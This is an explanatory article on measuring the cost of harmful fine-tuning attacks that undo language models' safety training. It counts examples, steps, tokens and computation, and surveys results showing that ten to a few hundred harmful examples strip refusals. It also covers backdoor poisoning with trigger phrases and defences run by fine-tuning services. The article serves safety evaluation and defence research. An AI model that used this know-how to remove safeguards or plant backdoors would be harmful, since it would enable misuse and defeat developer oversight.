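# Data budget as a measure of attack cost: how many harmful examples it takes to undo a model's safety training

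## What a data budget counts and how it is defined

In research on language model safety, a data budget is the number of distinct harmful examples an attacker trains a model on to undo its safety training. Researchers use it, along with counts of training steps, text, computation and attempts, to measure how much effort an attack takes and how much a defence adds to it.

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer first sets the weights through pretraining, in which the network learns to predict an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model most of its abilities, including some the developer doesn't want it to have. In the next stage, safety training, the developer usually shows the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then rewards it for answers that people prefer. *On Evaluating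 the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) calls this refusal training. It produces a refusal safeguard, which means that the model declines harmful requests it could still answer. Knowledge removal is a more ambitious approach that aims to leave the model without the dangerous knowledge, either by training the knowledge out (unlearning) or by filtering the relevant documents from the pretraining text.

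Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples make the model comply with harmful requests or regain dangerous knowledge. A typical harmful example pairs a harmful request with an answer that fulfils it. When the aim is to restore knowledge, an example may instead be a passage of scientific text.

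An attacker can retrain a model in two ways. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download this open-weight model and retrain it in private. The developer may instead keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads examples and the company runs the training and charges by the amount of text. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) describes OpenAI's pricing at the time this way. The company can inspect the examples and screen the retrained model's answers. As Qi and colleagues point out, monitoring, moderation and access controls do nothing once the weights are public, so any protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights themselves.

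### Raising the attacker's cost

Nobody knows how to make released weights impossible to retrain for harm, which is the starting point of *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The more modest aim of making harmful retraining harder goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which proposed preparing a model before release so that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", while everyone else could still use it.

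Their paper separates two kinds of cost. If examples are scarce, the defender wants the model to learn little from each one. Henderson and colleagues express this by fixing the number of examples, n, and comparing two attackers: one starts from the released model, the other from a network with random weights. Each tries a set F of training procedures and keeps the best result. The released model's advantage is

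advantage(n) = best result from the released model − best result from random weights.

An ideal defence brings this difference to zero or below, so that pretraining saves the attacker no data. If examples are plentiful, even the random network may eventually learn the task, and the released model helps the attacker by saving computation. The comparison then fixes the level of performance and measures how much less computation the attacker needs to reach it when starting from the released model instead of random weights. In both versions, the size of F loosely represents the attacker's resources.

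The paper's experiment is small and covers only data cost. It used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies, and aimed to stop the model from learning to identify a person's gender while keeping its ability to identify their profession. With the original text, a random network reached over 90% accuracy on gender from ten examples, so pretraining could save an attacker almost no data. The experimenters therefore replaced the pronouns to make the task harder. They gave the attacker 50 training trials with different settings and repeated this search six times. A model prepared against simulated fine-tuning did about as badly as the random network at every data size. An older method, which removed the gender information without simulating fine-tuning, made no apparent difference to the attacker's results.

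### Examples, steps, tokens and computation

A data budget is the number of distinct harmful examples used in an attack, and it measures how much material an attacker has to write, buy or find. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained on 9,000 distinct harmful examples, so their data budget was 9,000. The budget does not reflect how long the examples are, how well they suit the attacker's purpose, or how many times the attacker reuses them.

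Training software works through the examples in small groups called batches, which here contain eight examples each. For each batch, it calculates which change to the weights would make the desired answers more likely, then makes that change once. Each update is called a step. Steps are easy to count and most papers report them, but the number of examples in a step depends on the batch size. With a batch of 64, the software reads eight times as many examples before each update as with a batch of eight.

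The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The model learns almost nothing if the rate is too low and loses its general ability if it is too high. Attackers usually vary the rate over a run according to a schedule, raising it during a warmup period and lowering it afterwards. The learning rate is not part of the attack cost because changing it takes no extra resources, but it can change the number of steps an attack needs several times over.

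An epoch is one complete pass through the examples. With 9,000 examples in batches of eight, an epoch takes 1,125 steps. The attack ran for three epochs, or 3,375 steps and 27,000 example passes, counting each reuse of an example. Zloczower and colleagues give the general rule that after s steps of their attack, the model has trained on min(8s, 9,000) distinct examples in 8s example passes. The two numbers are equal up to step 1,125. After that, further training adds passes but requires no new examples.

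Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. Counting tokens accounts for the length of the examples, which counting example passes does not. But different models divide the same text differently, so the same attack can have a different token count on each model. Researchers also differ in which tokens they count. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, plot only the tokens in the answers because their training objective ignores the requests.

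Computation takes in the size of the model as well. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations in a training run at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a parameter is one adjustable weight. About two of the six operations go into producing a prediction and about four into working out the update. The rule assumes that the attacker trains every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, needs fewer operations.

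The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which the rule converts to about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. The developers had pretrained the same model on 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, so the attack took roughly 1/1,800 of the computation used for pretraining. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors, while pretraining took some 15,600 processor-hours. By processor time, the fraction is therefore larger, about 1/460, presumably because the attack used its hardware less efficiently.

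Some researchers want to compare attacks by the computation they use. For attacks that query a model without retraining it, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that evaluators who allow every attack the same number of queries overlook large differences in the computation those queries require, and that a model that seems robust by query count can fail badly when computation is measured instead. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, with training steps in place of queries. However, computation does not include the work of collecting examples, which may be the harder part for some attackers.

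### Data, training and search budgets

An attacker has three separate budgets. The data budget is the number of distinct harmful examples, or tokens of harmful text. The training budget is how long the attacker trains on them, including repeats, measured in steps, example passes or computation. The search budget is the number of complete runs the attacker may try, with different settings or random seeds, before keeping the best. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples.

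A study can increase one budget while holding the others fixed. Zloczower and colleagues state that they varied the attacker's training time, not the number of distinct examples. They ran each attack at three learning rates with one seed each, so the search budget was three runs per attack. Qi and colleagues repeated earlier attacks with the same data and settings but five different seeds, which sometimes reversed the original conclusion.

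A larger search budget raises an attacker's chance of success. If one run breaks a defence with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 20%, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who tries once will therefore probably report that the defence held, while an attacker who tries five times will probably break it. The five runs use five times the computation but no additional examples, so a defence that makes attacks unreliable increases the computation an attacker needs without changing the data budget.

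Which budget constrains attackers is an open question. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker has enough examples but limited computation. Henderson and colleagues assumed the reverse in their experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much of a bottleneck obtaining training data can be. The assumption that examples are scarce looks weak for ordinary harmful requests, because researchers have already published collections with thousands of them. It is more plausible for specialised technical knowledge.

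### Why steps alone cannot rank attacks

Three attacks from the literature, described by their settings only, show how much depends on the unit.

| Attack | Steps | Batch size | Example passes | Distinct examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 | 9,000 | at most 13.8 million |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 | up to 50,000 | depends on sequence length |
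| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 305 million |

The attack with 3,375 steps at batch size 8 has more than three times as many steps as the attack with 1,000 steps at batch size 64, but less than half as many example passes. A reader who saw only the step counts would wrongly conclude that a defence that held against the first attack had withstood more training than one that held against the second.

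Counting tokens complicates the order further. Zloczower and colleagues cut every example off at 512 tokens, so their 27,000 passes cannot exceed 13.8 million tokens. The 64,000 sequences in the 1,000-step attack would total 12.8 million tokens at 200 tokens each and 131 million at 2,048 each, so the two attacks can't be ranked by amount of text without knowing that sequence length. The 10,000-step attack is the largest on every count in the table, but its step count understates the gap because it processes about 30,000 tokens per step, while a batch of eight examples capped at 512 tokens contains at most 4,096.

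O'Brien and colleagues also found it difficult to compare the training configurations of their attack and ten earlier ones. Their survey lists up to 3,000 steps at batch size 1 for Łucki and colleagues, and up to 500 steps at batch size 128 for Tamirisa and colleagues. Multiplying steps by batch size gives Tamirisa and colleagues about 21 times as many example passes, despite using a sixth of the steps. This ratio is approximate because the survey lists the largest value of each setting separately, and those values may not come from the same run.

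Converting the two data budgets to the same unit does not make them equivalent, because the data differ in content and purpose. The 9,000 examples are harmful requests with answers, meant to overcome a model's refusals. The 305 million tokens are scientific text, meant to teach a model biology that its developers had kept out of pretraining.

### The immunization conditions

A defender needs more than resistance to a given amount of training, since a model that answered every question with noise would resist harmful fine-tuning very well but would be useless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a defence, modelled loosely on immunity to disease: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

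To define resistance, the defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and a threshold, φ, which is the highest acceptable value of f. Let f(t) be the harmfulness of the defended model after t steps of harmful fine-tuning. Strong resistance means that f(t) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance means that the model may eventually cross the threshold, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The paper suggests setting φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. It also discusses a looser standard, under which the defended model need only end up less harmful than the undefended model after a successful attack. The paper does not treat meeting this standard as a real defence, but does treat it as a useful first target on difficult datasets.

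Stability requires the defended model to do about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Generalization requires a defence prepared with one set of harmful examples to stop an attacker who uses another. The two sets may come from the same domain, such as toxic text, or from different domains, which is harder. Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, reaching similar performance in a similar number of steps. The paper treats trainability as optional but argues that a defence that blocked all fine-tuning would give many people with no bad intentions a reason to remove it.

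No finite experiment can establish strong resistance, because the next step might cross the threshold. Establishing it requires a proof or a mechanism that locks the weights, and the paper points to cryptographic methods as a possible route. It also requires a restriction on the attacker, because no property of the released weights can prevent someone with enough computation from discarding them and training a new model from scratch. The paper excludes such attackers, and Rosati and colleagues also exclude those with the resources to distil the model, that is, to train a new one on its outputs.

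### The break point and its bounds

Weak resistance is the standard that experiments can speak to. Stated in steps it is incomplete, since the number of steps depends on the learning rate, the batch size and everything else the attacker chooses. The full set of choices is the attack recipe: data, learning rate, schedule, batch size, duration and which weights to train. What a defender wants to know is the cost of the cheapest recipe that works, and this is the break point:

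B = min { c(r) : r ∈ R, H(r) > φ, U(r) ≥ ρ · U₀ }.

Here R is the set of recipes open to the attacker, and c(r) is the cost of recipe r. H(r) is the harmfulness of the model after the attack, and φ is the threshold that H(r) must pass. U(r) is the attacked model's general ability, U₀ is its ability before the attack, and ρ is the share of U₀ that the model must keep, for example 90%. The condition on ability is included because the attacker wants a model that still works. In the threat model of Zloczower and colleagues, an attack that yields harmful but incoherent text has failed. Rosati and colleagues apply a similar condition by counting a run as collapsed once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled.

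A model has a separate break point for each unit used to measure the budget, and the recipe that reaches it may differ from unit to unit. An attacker with few examples can train on them many times, while one with little computation would prefer to train on each example only once. Anyone who claims that a defence "withstands" some budget therefore has to specify the unit, both thresholds and the set R.

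A successful attack gives an upper bound on B: if recipe r works, then B ≤ c(r). A failed attack gives no lower bound, because a different recipe might succeed with the same amount of data or less. Even a thousand failures don't establish a lower bound, although they may reasonably raise confidence in one if the recipes were varied and well chosen. Evaluators can only take the minimum c(r) over the successful recipes they tried, so limited testing can overestimate B and make the model look harder to attack than it is.

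The number of steps needed to undo a defence can depend heavily on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues attacked a model protected by TAR, a defence that trains against simulated attacks, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Guessing scores 25%. At a learning rate of 10^-6, the model still scored only 31% after 510 steps. At 3 × 10^-5, it passed 60% after an average of 66 steps. An evaluator who tried only the lower rate could have truthfully reported that the defence withstood 510 steps.

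Estimating the break point from early checkpoints of a long attack can also overstate it. Zloczower and colleagues saved their attacked models at 21 points, several within the first 337 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up. An attacker who planned to train for only 100 steps would have chosen a shorter warmup and might have got further in that time. The step at which a long run first crosses the threshold is therefore an upper bound on the break point, and possibly a loose one.

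Engineers in other fields handle the problem by restricting R explicitly. Qi and colleagues cite the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks, and buyers understand this. A defence tested against a stated family of recipes, up to a stated budget, can support a similarly limited claim.

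The break point also reduces an attack to one number. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object to tests that measure a model only before and after an attack, because a model that fails at step 50 may end in the same state as one that holds until step 400. The break point distinguishes these two models, but it does not measure how harmful a model was during the attack or how far its ability fell. Dahlgren and Muhamed instead propose a score that multiplies safety by ability and adds up the product over the whole run.

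### The ratio to an undefended reference

A break point of 66 steps means little without knowing how many steps the same model would have needed with no defence. The usual remedy is an undefended reference: the same model without the defence, attacked with the same recipe. Dividing one cost by the other gives

ratio = cost of breaking the defended model ÷ cost of breaking the undefended reference.

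A ratio of 1 means that the defence added nothing. Both runs use the same judge, dataset and batch size, which removes most of the differences that make results from separate papers hard to compare. If no data is reused, the ratio is also about the same in steps, example passes and tokens. Reusing data can make the ratio in distinct examples smaller than the ratio in steps. Suppose, under the settings of Zloczower and colleagues, that the undefended model broke at step 500 and the defended one at step 3,000. The ratio would be 6 in steps but only 2.25 in distinct examples, because the undefended run would have used 4,000 examples, while the defended run would have used all 9,000 available and then repeated them.

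The table from Rosati and colleagues includes an undefended model, so we can calculate the ratio of defended to undefended steps. At a learning rate of 10^-5, the TAR model took 66 steps on average to cross the threshold and the undefended model took 20, a ratio of 3.3. At 3 × 10^-5 the figures were 66 and 10, which doubles the ratio to 6.6 with no change in the defence. Part of each ratio reflects different starting scores, since the undefended model began at 48% on the test and the TAR model at 29%. The counts also appear to advance in tens, so the undefended model may have crossed the threshold before step 10.

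Each number in the ratio is the fewest harmful examples that anyone has found to be enough for a successful attack. Each is therefore an upper bound on the true break point, and the ratio of two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true ratio. Evaluators will tend to overstate the defence if they tune the attack on the undefended model and reuse those settings on the defended one, and to understate it if they tune only against the defended model. A fair comparison gives both models the same search budget and uses the best attack found on each.

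## Experiments on ordinary safety-trained models

The ratio of defended to undefended data budgets needs a baseline, the amount of harmful fine-tuning data that undoes refusals in a model with ordinary safety training and no special defence. The best-known measurement is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It covers two models current at the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service.

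### Ten, fifty and a hundred examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then gave it 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Model | Before the attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
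|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples caused almost all of the increase in harmfulness, at a cost of less than $0.20. Llama-2 took somewhat more examples. At a harmfulness threshold of 75%, these results put the break point at no more than 10 examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no more than 50 for Llama-2.

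Because the number of epochs was fixed, the attacks with more examples also involved more training. Llama-2 trained in batches of ten, so the smallest attack took 5 steps and the largest took 50. The table therefore can't show whether Llama-2 needed more distinct examples or just more steps. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did vary the number of epochs for the 100-example attack and found that it made little difference, but that result may not hold for ten examples.

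Another of their experiments suggests that repetition can matter a great deal when examples are few. It used ten examples of a different kind, with no toxic content. With the data budget fixed at those ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2 was already at 54.2% after three epochs and peaked at 72.1% after five.

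The choice of examples matters too. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2 with ten harmful examples of their own, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the original experiment. GPT-4 gave its highest harmfulness rating to about 75% of the answers, compared with 50% in the original. The test requests differed slightly, so the examples may not account for the whole gap.

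The result also depends on how researchers define a successful attack. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the 100-example attack with the original data. GPT-4's average ratings were close to the earlier ones, at 4.68 for Llama-2 (previously 4.54) and 4.86 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (previously 4.82). But Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. By that rule, the success rate was 94.9% for Llama-2 and 75.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Llama-2 looked easier to break, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had looked easier under the original rule.

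### Other early counts and their cost

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, retrained eight open-weight models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples. Each attack took no more than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The retrained models answered harmful questions, including some in three subject areas missing from the training data, and still responded sensibly to ordinary requests.

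This attack used the same data budget as the largest one in Qi, Zeng and colleagues, but a different amount of training. Yang and colleagues set the batch size to 128, so all 100 examples fitted into one batch and each epoch took a single step. They trained their 7-billion-parameter models for 25 epochs, or 25 steps and 2,500 example passes. The earlier 100-example attack on Llama-2 took twice as many steps (50) but a fifth as many passes (500).

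Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a stronger model would resist better. They trained GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, on 340 examples totalling 87,743 tokens. It gave harmful answers to 6.8% of 59 test requests before the attack and 94.9% afterwards. The 340 examples were those left after Zhan and colleagues discarded unusable ones, so fewer might have been enough. The retrained model still refused some harder requests that were less like its training data, and directly answered 10 of 16.

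Zhan and colleagues also estimated the cost of repeating the attack. Producing and checking the examples cost about $180, or roughly 53 cents per example, and training GPT-4 on them cost about $63, or roughly 19 cents per example. Data was the larger expense, but the total of under $245 would deter few attackers.

The cost of removing safety training from open-weight models fell quickly. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used one GPU and less than $200 to retrain models with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost at under $2.50 for a newer Llama model of the same size and under $0.50 for one with 8 billion parameters. It attributes the fall to better training algorithms, which cut training time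 from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. These improvements make an attack cheaper even if it needs the same number of examples.

### Counts on later models

Researchers still use the early datasets. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, used the 100 examples from Qi, Zeng and colleagues as one of its standard attacks. The most useful figures for newer models come from *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026). To get an undefended baseline for their own defence, Goel, Maji and Mazumder trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024, on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 0.3–8.7% to 96–97%.

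These results don't suggest that ordinary safety training has become harder to undo, but they don't show the smallest budget that would undo it, because Goel and colleagues didn't look for it. They chose a generous budget of 6,000 example passes, 120 times as many as in the ten-example attack on Llama-2. They also tested the models on HEx-PHI, the same collection of 300 harmful requests that supplied the 300 training examples, so the models may have answered partly from memory. On four other sets of requests, the average share of harmful answers ranged from 31% to 85%, so the loss of refusals did extend beyond the training examples, though less uniformly than the 97% figure suggests.

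In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions. When only 1% of the data was harmful, the same five undefended models fulfilled between 70% and 93% of harmful requests.

For small open-weight models, the number of harmful examples needed to undo safety training has not visibly changed since 2023. A few dozen to a few hundred are still enough. Goel and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and none from 2025 or 2026, so applying their figures to the most capable models of late 2026 would be a guess.

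### Why so few examples are enough

After five steps of training on ten examples, Llama-2 gave fully harmful answers to half of 330 requests that were not in its training examples. The requests covered 11 kinds of harmful task. Ten examples can't teach a model to carry out that many kinds of task, so the simplest explanation is that Llama-2 could already carry them out and the training removed only its tendency to refuse.

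The GPT-4 experiment supports this explanation. The answers in its training data came from a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, which is unlikely to have taught GPT-4 much it didn't know. GPT-4 scored 82.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before this training and 81.3% after it.

Leong and colleagues divided refusal in Llama-2 into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, beginning the answer with a refusal, and carrying the refusal through. They studied recognition with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. Llama-2 processes text through a stack of layers, and in the original model, probes could reliably separate harmful from harmless requests from about the 14th layer to the last. After training on ten harmful examples, the signal still appeared at the 14th layer but weakened sharply after the 19th. The model apparently still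 detected that a request was harmful, but less of that information reached the layers that determine its answer.

An attack with the toxicity-free examples left the signal almost unchanged throughout, but the model's answers were about as harmful. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) bases a defence for code-writing models on this distinction.

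Other evidence suggests that refusals depend on the first few words of the answer. For comparison, Goel and colleagues tested a defence called constrained fine-tuning, which mainly limits how far training can change the opening of an answer. After the attack with 300 examples, the share of fulfilled requests was 4% to 14% with this defence, compared with 96% to 97% without a defence. Protecting the opening would probably not help so much if refusals depended mostly on knowledge or judgement spread through the whole answer. But refusals can't depend on the opening alone, because when Leong and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal, the attacked models often failed to continue it and produced harmful content anyway.

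The claim that an attack leaves a model's abilities intact also needs some qualification. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 100-example attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 98% of its MMLU score but only 85% of its score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. If a break point required the model to keep 90% of its ability, the attack would succeed by MMLU but fail by ARC-Challenge.

This explanation applies to refusal safeguards only, not to knowledge removal.

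### Loss of refusals without harmful examples

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety training, and a count of harmful examples doesn't capture this effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained their two models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two such collections of instructions and answers. With Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. With Dolly, it rose to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2. These increases were much smaller than those caused by ten harmful examples. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further.

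How much safety a model loses depends on the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 1,000 examples of summarising dialogue, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose only from 3.3% to 6.5%. After training on grade-school mathematics, the five models that Goel and colleagues studied fulfilled between 11% and 29% of harmful requests.

The most extreme result is in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023). OpenAI's filter blocked the harmful datasets the researchers tried to use on GPT-4 but allowed harmless ones. Training on harmless data raised GPT-4's mean harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on the five-point scale. Under the definition used so far, the data budget for this attack was zero because it used no harmful examples. Such cases require counting all the training examples, and a careful experiment would compare each attack that uses harmful data with a training run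 of the same length on harmless data.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) proposes a method for finding the examples responsible, even if they look innocent. It calculates each training example's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's weights, and checks whether this matches the direction that would make harmful outputs more likely. The first test used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code also makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the best case, the method ranked an insecure example above a closely matched secure one 86.5% of the time. A reliable version would let researchers count examples by the damage they do rather than by how harmful they look.

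### Harmful examples mixed into ordinary data

An attacker who uses a company's fine-tuning service has a reason to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. Studies of this situation usually fix the total number of examples, n, and report the harmful share, p. *Vaccine* (2024), an early defence for such services, defaults to p = 10% and n = 1,000, and *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) uses the same values. The data budget is the number of harmful examples, p × n, so we need both values to calculate it. The table below shows the calculation for three mixtures, using the 20 epochs and batch size of 5 from the *Vaccine* experiments.

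| Mixture | Harmful share | Harmful examples | Harmful example passes | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful in 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 harmful in 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 harmful in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The two mixtures with 10% harmful examples would do equal damage if the share decided the outcome, while the two with 100 harmful examples would do equal damage if the count did. The results for the undefended model in *Vaccine* allow a rough check, because the experiments varied the share and the total number of examples separately.

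| Harmful examples | Total examples | Share | Total steps | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 5% | 2,000 | 49.6% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 4,000 | 52.8% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5% | 8,000 | 57.6% |
| 125 | 2,500 | 5% | 10,000 | 61.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 55.2% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 60.0% |

The share of harmful examples isn't enough to predict the result. With the share held at 5%, unsafe answers rose from 49.6% to 61.4% as the dataset grew. With 100 harmful examples, halving the share from 10% to 5% made no clear difference, since the 2.4-point gap is within the sampling error for 500 test requests. The number of harmful examples doesn't fully explain the result either, because 125 in the largest dataset did about as much damage as 200 in a smaller one. The larger datasets also involved more training steps, so these figures can't separate the effect of more harmful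 data from that of longer training.

The range is also oddly narrow. The undefended model gave unsafe answers 48.6% of the time even after training on data with no harmful examples, and adding 200 harmful examples raised the figure by only 11 points. This model was a pretrained Llama-2 that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, and it started out much less safe than Meta's chat version, which went from 0.3% to 80% after training on 50 examples. The two experiments have no common baseline, so we can't use one to interpret the budget in the other.

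*Booster* (2024) gives one reason to expect the number of harmful examples to matter more than their share of the training data. It compares training on harmful data with training on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Training on harmful data substantially reduced the model's loss on harmful examples, meaning the model got better at reproducing them, while training on SST2 did not reduce that loss. If ordinary examples neither teach the harmful behaviour nor undo it, adding more of them should change little.

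Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the question more directly using backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a request contains a particular trigger phrase. Their poisoned examples trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to fulfil harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For every poisoned example they added one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, and they mixed both kinds into 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary examples. They trained each model for one epoch and reported the median of five runs. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in ordinary data had little effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples.

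The number of poisoned examples needed was constant only while other settings stayed the same. Lower learning rates required more of them. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough later training on ordinary data almost completely removed the backdoor. Twenty examples could install a backdoor at the beginning of training but not at the end, an effect that Souly and colleagues could not fully explain. In related pretraining experiments, putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, as well as enough poisoned examples.

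Adding ordinary data may weaken a general loss of refusals more than it weakens a backdoor. Wang and colleagues took the 100 harmful examples that had given a success rate of 94.9% on Llama-2 and mixed them with 1,000 ordinary ones. The rate fell to 72.0% when the ordinary task was summarising dialogue and to 55.6% when it was writing database queries. The number of harmful examples was the same in all three runs, so both the presence of ordinary data and its subject affected the result. Backdoors may be less affected because the trigger gives the model an easy way to separate the two behaviours, so ordinary examples interfere less with what it learns from the poisoned ones. Neither paper tests this explanation.

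In the mixtures that Goel and colleagues used, the share of harmful examples made little difference. On average, their five undefended models fulfilled about 82% of harmful requests when 1% of the mixture was harmful and 83% when 9% was. The attack had probably reached its maximum effect at the lowest share.

On balance, the count is a better guide to an attack's strength than the share, if the number of epochs and the learning rate are the same. A defence that withstands "10% harmful data" in a set of 1,000 has been tested against only 100 harmful examples, while a customer who uploads 10,000 examples could include 1,000 at the same share. The share matters more for concealment. *Vaccine* points out that a service can more easily notice a dataset with a high proportion of harmful examples.

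### Defences applied by a fine-tuning service

In 2023, screening customers' fine-tuning data offered little protection. None of the 100 harmful examples from Qi, Zeng and colleagues triggered OpenAI's fine-tuning checks, and OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 21% of the harmful answers. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 its highest harmfulness rating. OpenAI's later filter blocked the harmful datasets in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, but screening for harmful content can't catch training data that has no harmful content in it.

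The service can also add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed different numbers of them with the 100 harmful examples that had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Ten safety examples reduced the rate to 72.1%, 50 to 26.4% and 100 to 23.0%, still far above the original rate.

Wang and colleagues used the backdoor technique defensively to make a small number of safety examples more effective. The service places a secret string of 150 random tokens before each safety example, so the model learns to associate the string with refusing. It then adds the same string, hidden from the user, to every conversation with the retrained model. The experiment used 11 safety examples and 100 harmful ones.

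| Attack success rate | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Attack, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 11 safety examples with the secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The defence almost restored Llama-2's original safety with about one safety example for every nine harmful ones. When the service left the secret string out of the conversation, the attack success rate rose to 26.2%. The method therefore works only if the company controls how people use the model and keeps the string secret, so it can't protect open-weight models.

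Goel and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. Their defence gives each batch a risk score, s, between 0 and 1. The score comes either from a judge model or from a probe that reads the model's internal activity before it answers. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

total loss = (1 − β) × loss on the customer's examples + β × departure from the original model, where β = 0.1 + 0.8s.

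For a batch with a risk score of 0, 90% of the weight goes to learning the customer's task, while for a score of 1, 90% goes to keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. After the attack with 300 examples and 20 epochs, the five models fulfilled between 1.7% and 9.1% of harmful requests, roughly the same as before the attack. Training with the probe took no longer than ordinary training, and training with the judge took about 18% longer. Both roughly doubled the memory required unless the service stored the original model's outputs in advance.

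The adaptive weighting contributed little to this result. In a separate test on two of the models, Goel and colleagues fixed β at 0.9 throughout the attack, and the models fulfilled 9.3% and 6.7% of harmful requests, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% under adaptive weighting. This makes sense because every batch in the attack was harmful. Adaptive weighting should be more useful for honest customers, whose harmless batches would otherwise face the same strong restriction.

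These two results don't show which defence has the higher break point. The researchers chose to test this defence with 300 harmful examples and the one with the secret string with 100, and they didn't keep adding examples in either case until the defence failed.

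## Tests that defence designers run on their own methods

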